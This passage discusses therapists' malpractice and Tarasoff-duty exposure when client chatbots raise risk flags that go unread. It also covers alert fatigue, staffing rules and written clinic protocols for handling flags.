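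A malpractice claim against the therapist in the United States would usually depend on whether a reasonably careful professional in the same position would have opened the flag, and whether opening it would have prevented the harm. The body scan case does not meet the second condition because the summary came too late. A suicide warning left in a queue for two days could meet both, and the audit trail would show when the alert arrived and that nobody had opened it.

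Access to flags can also affect what a court thinks a therapist should have known. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect a potential victim when they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous. A therapist without access to the chatbot could hardly know about a threat the client typed into it. If the threat was flagged on the therapist's dashboard, it is much easier to argue that the therapist should have known about it. How courts will treat unread chatbot flags is still unclear.

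Some clinics may conclude that it is safer not to monitor chatbot conversations. That would protect the therapist in some cases at the client's expense, but a court could still find it careless to give high-risk clients an unmonitored chatbot. It would also be unfair to hold the therapist responsible for every flag if most of them are false. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. Another speaker, Chase Chick, who runs a company that uses licensed counselors to step in, argued that regulations should require enough licensed staff for the number of users.

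A clinic can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in writing who reads flags, during which hours, how quickly, and who takes over during holidays. The vendor contract should match those decisions. The app's messages to clients matter as much, because a client who sees "Your therapist has been notified" at 2 a.m., when nobody will look until Monday, may wait for a call instead of phoning a crisis line.
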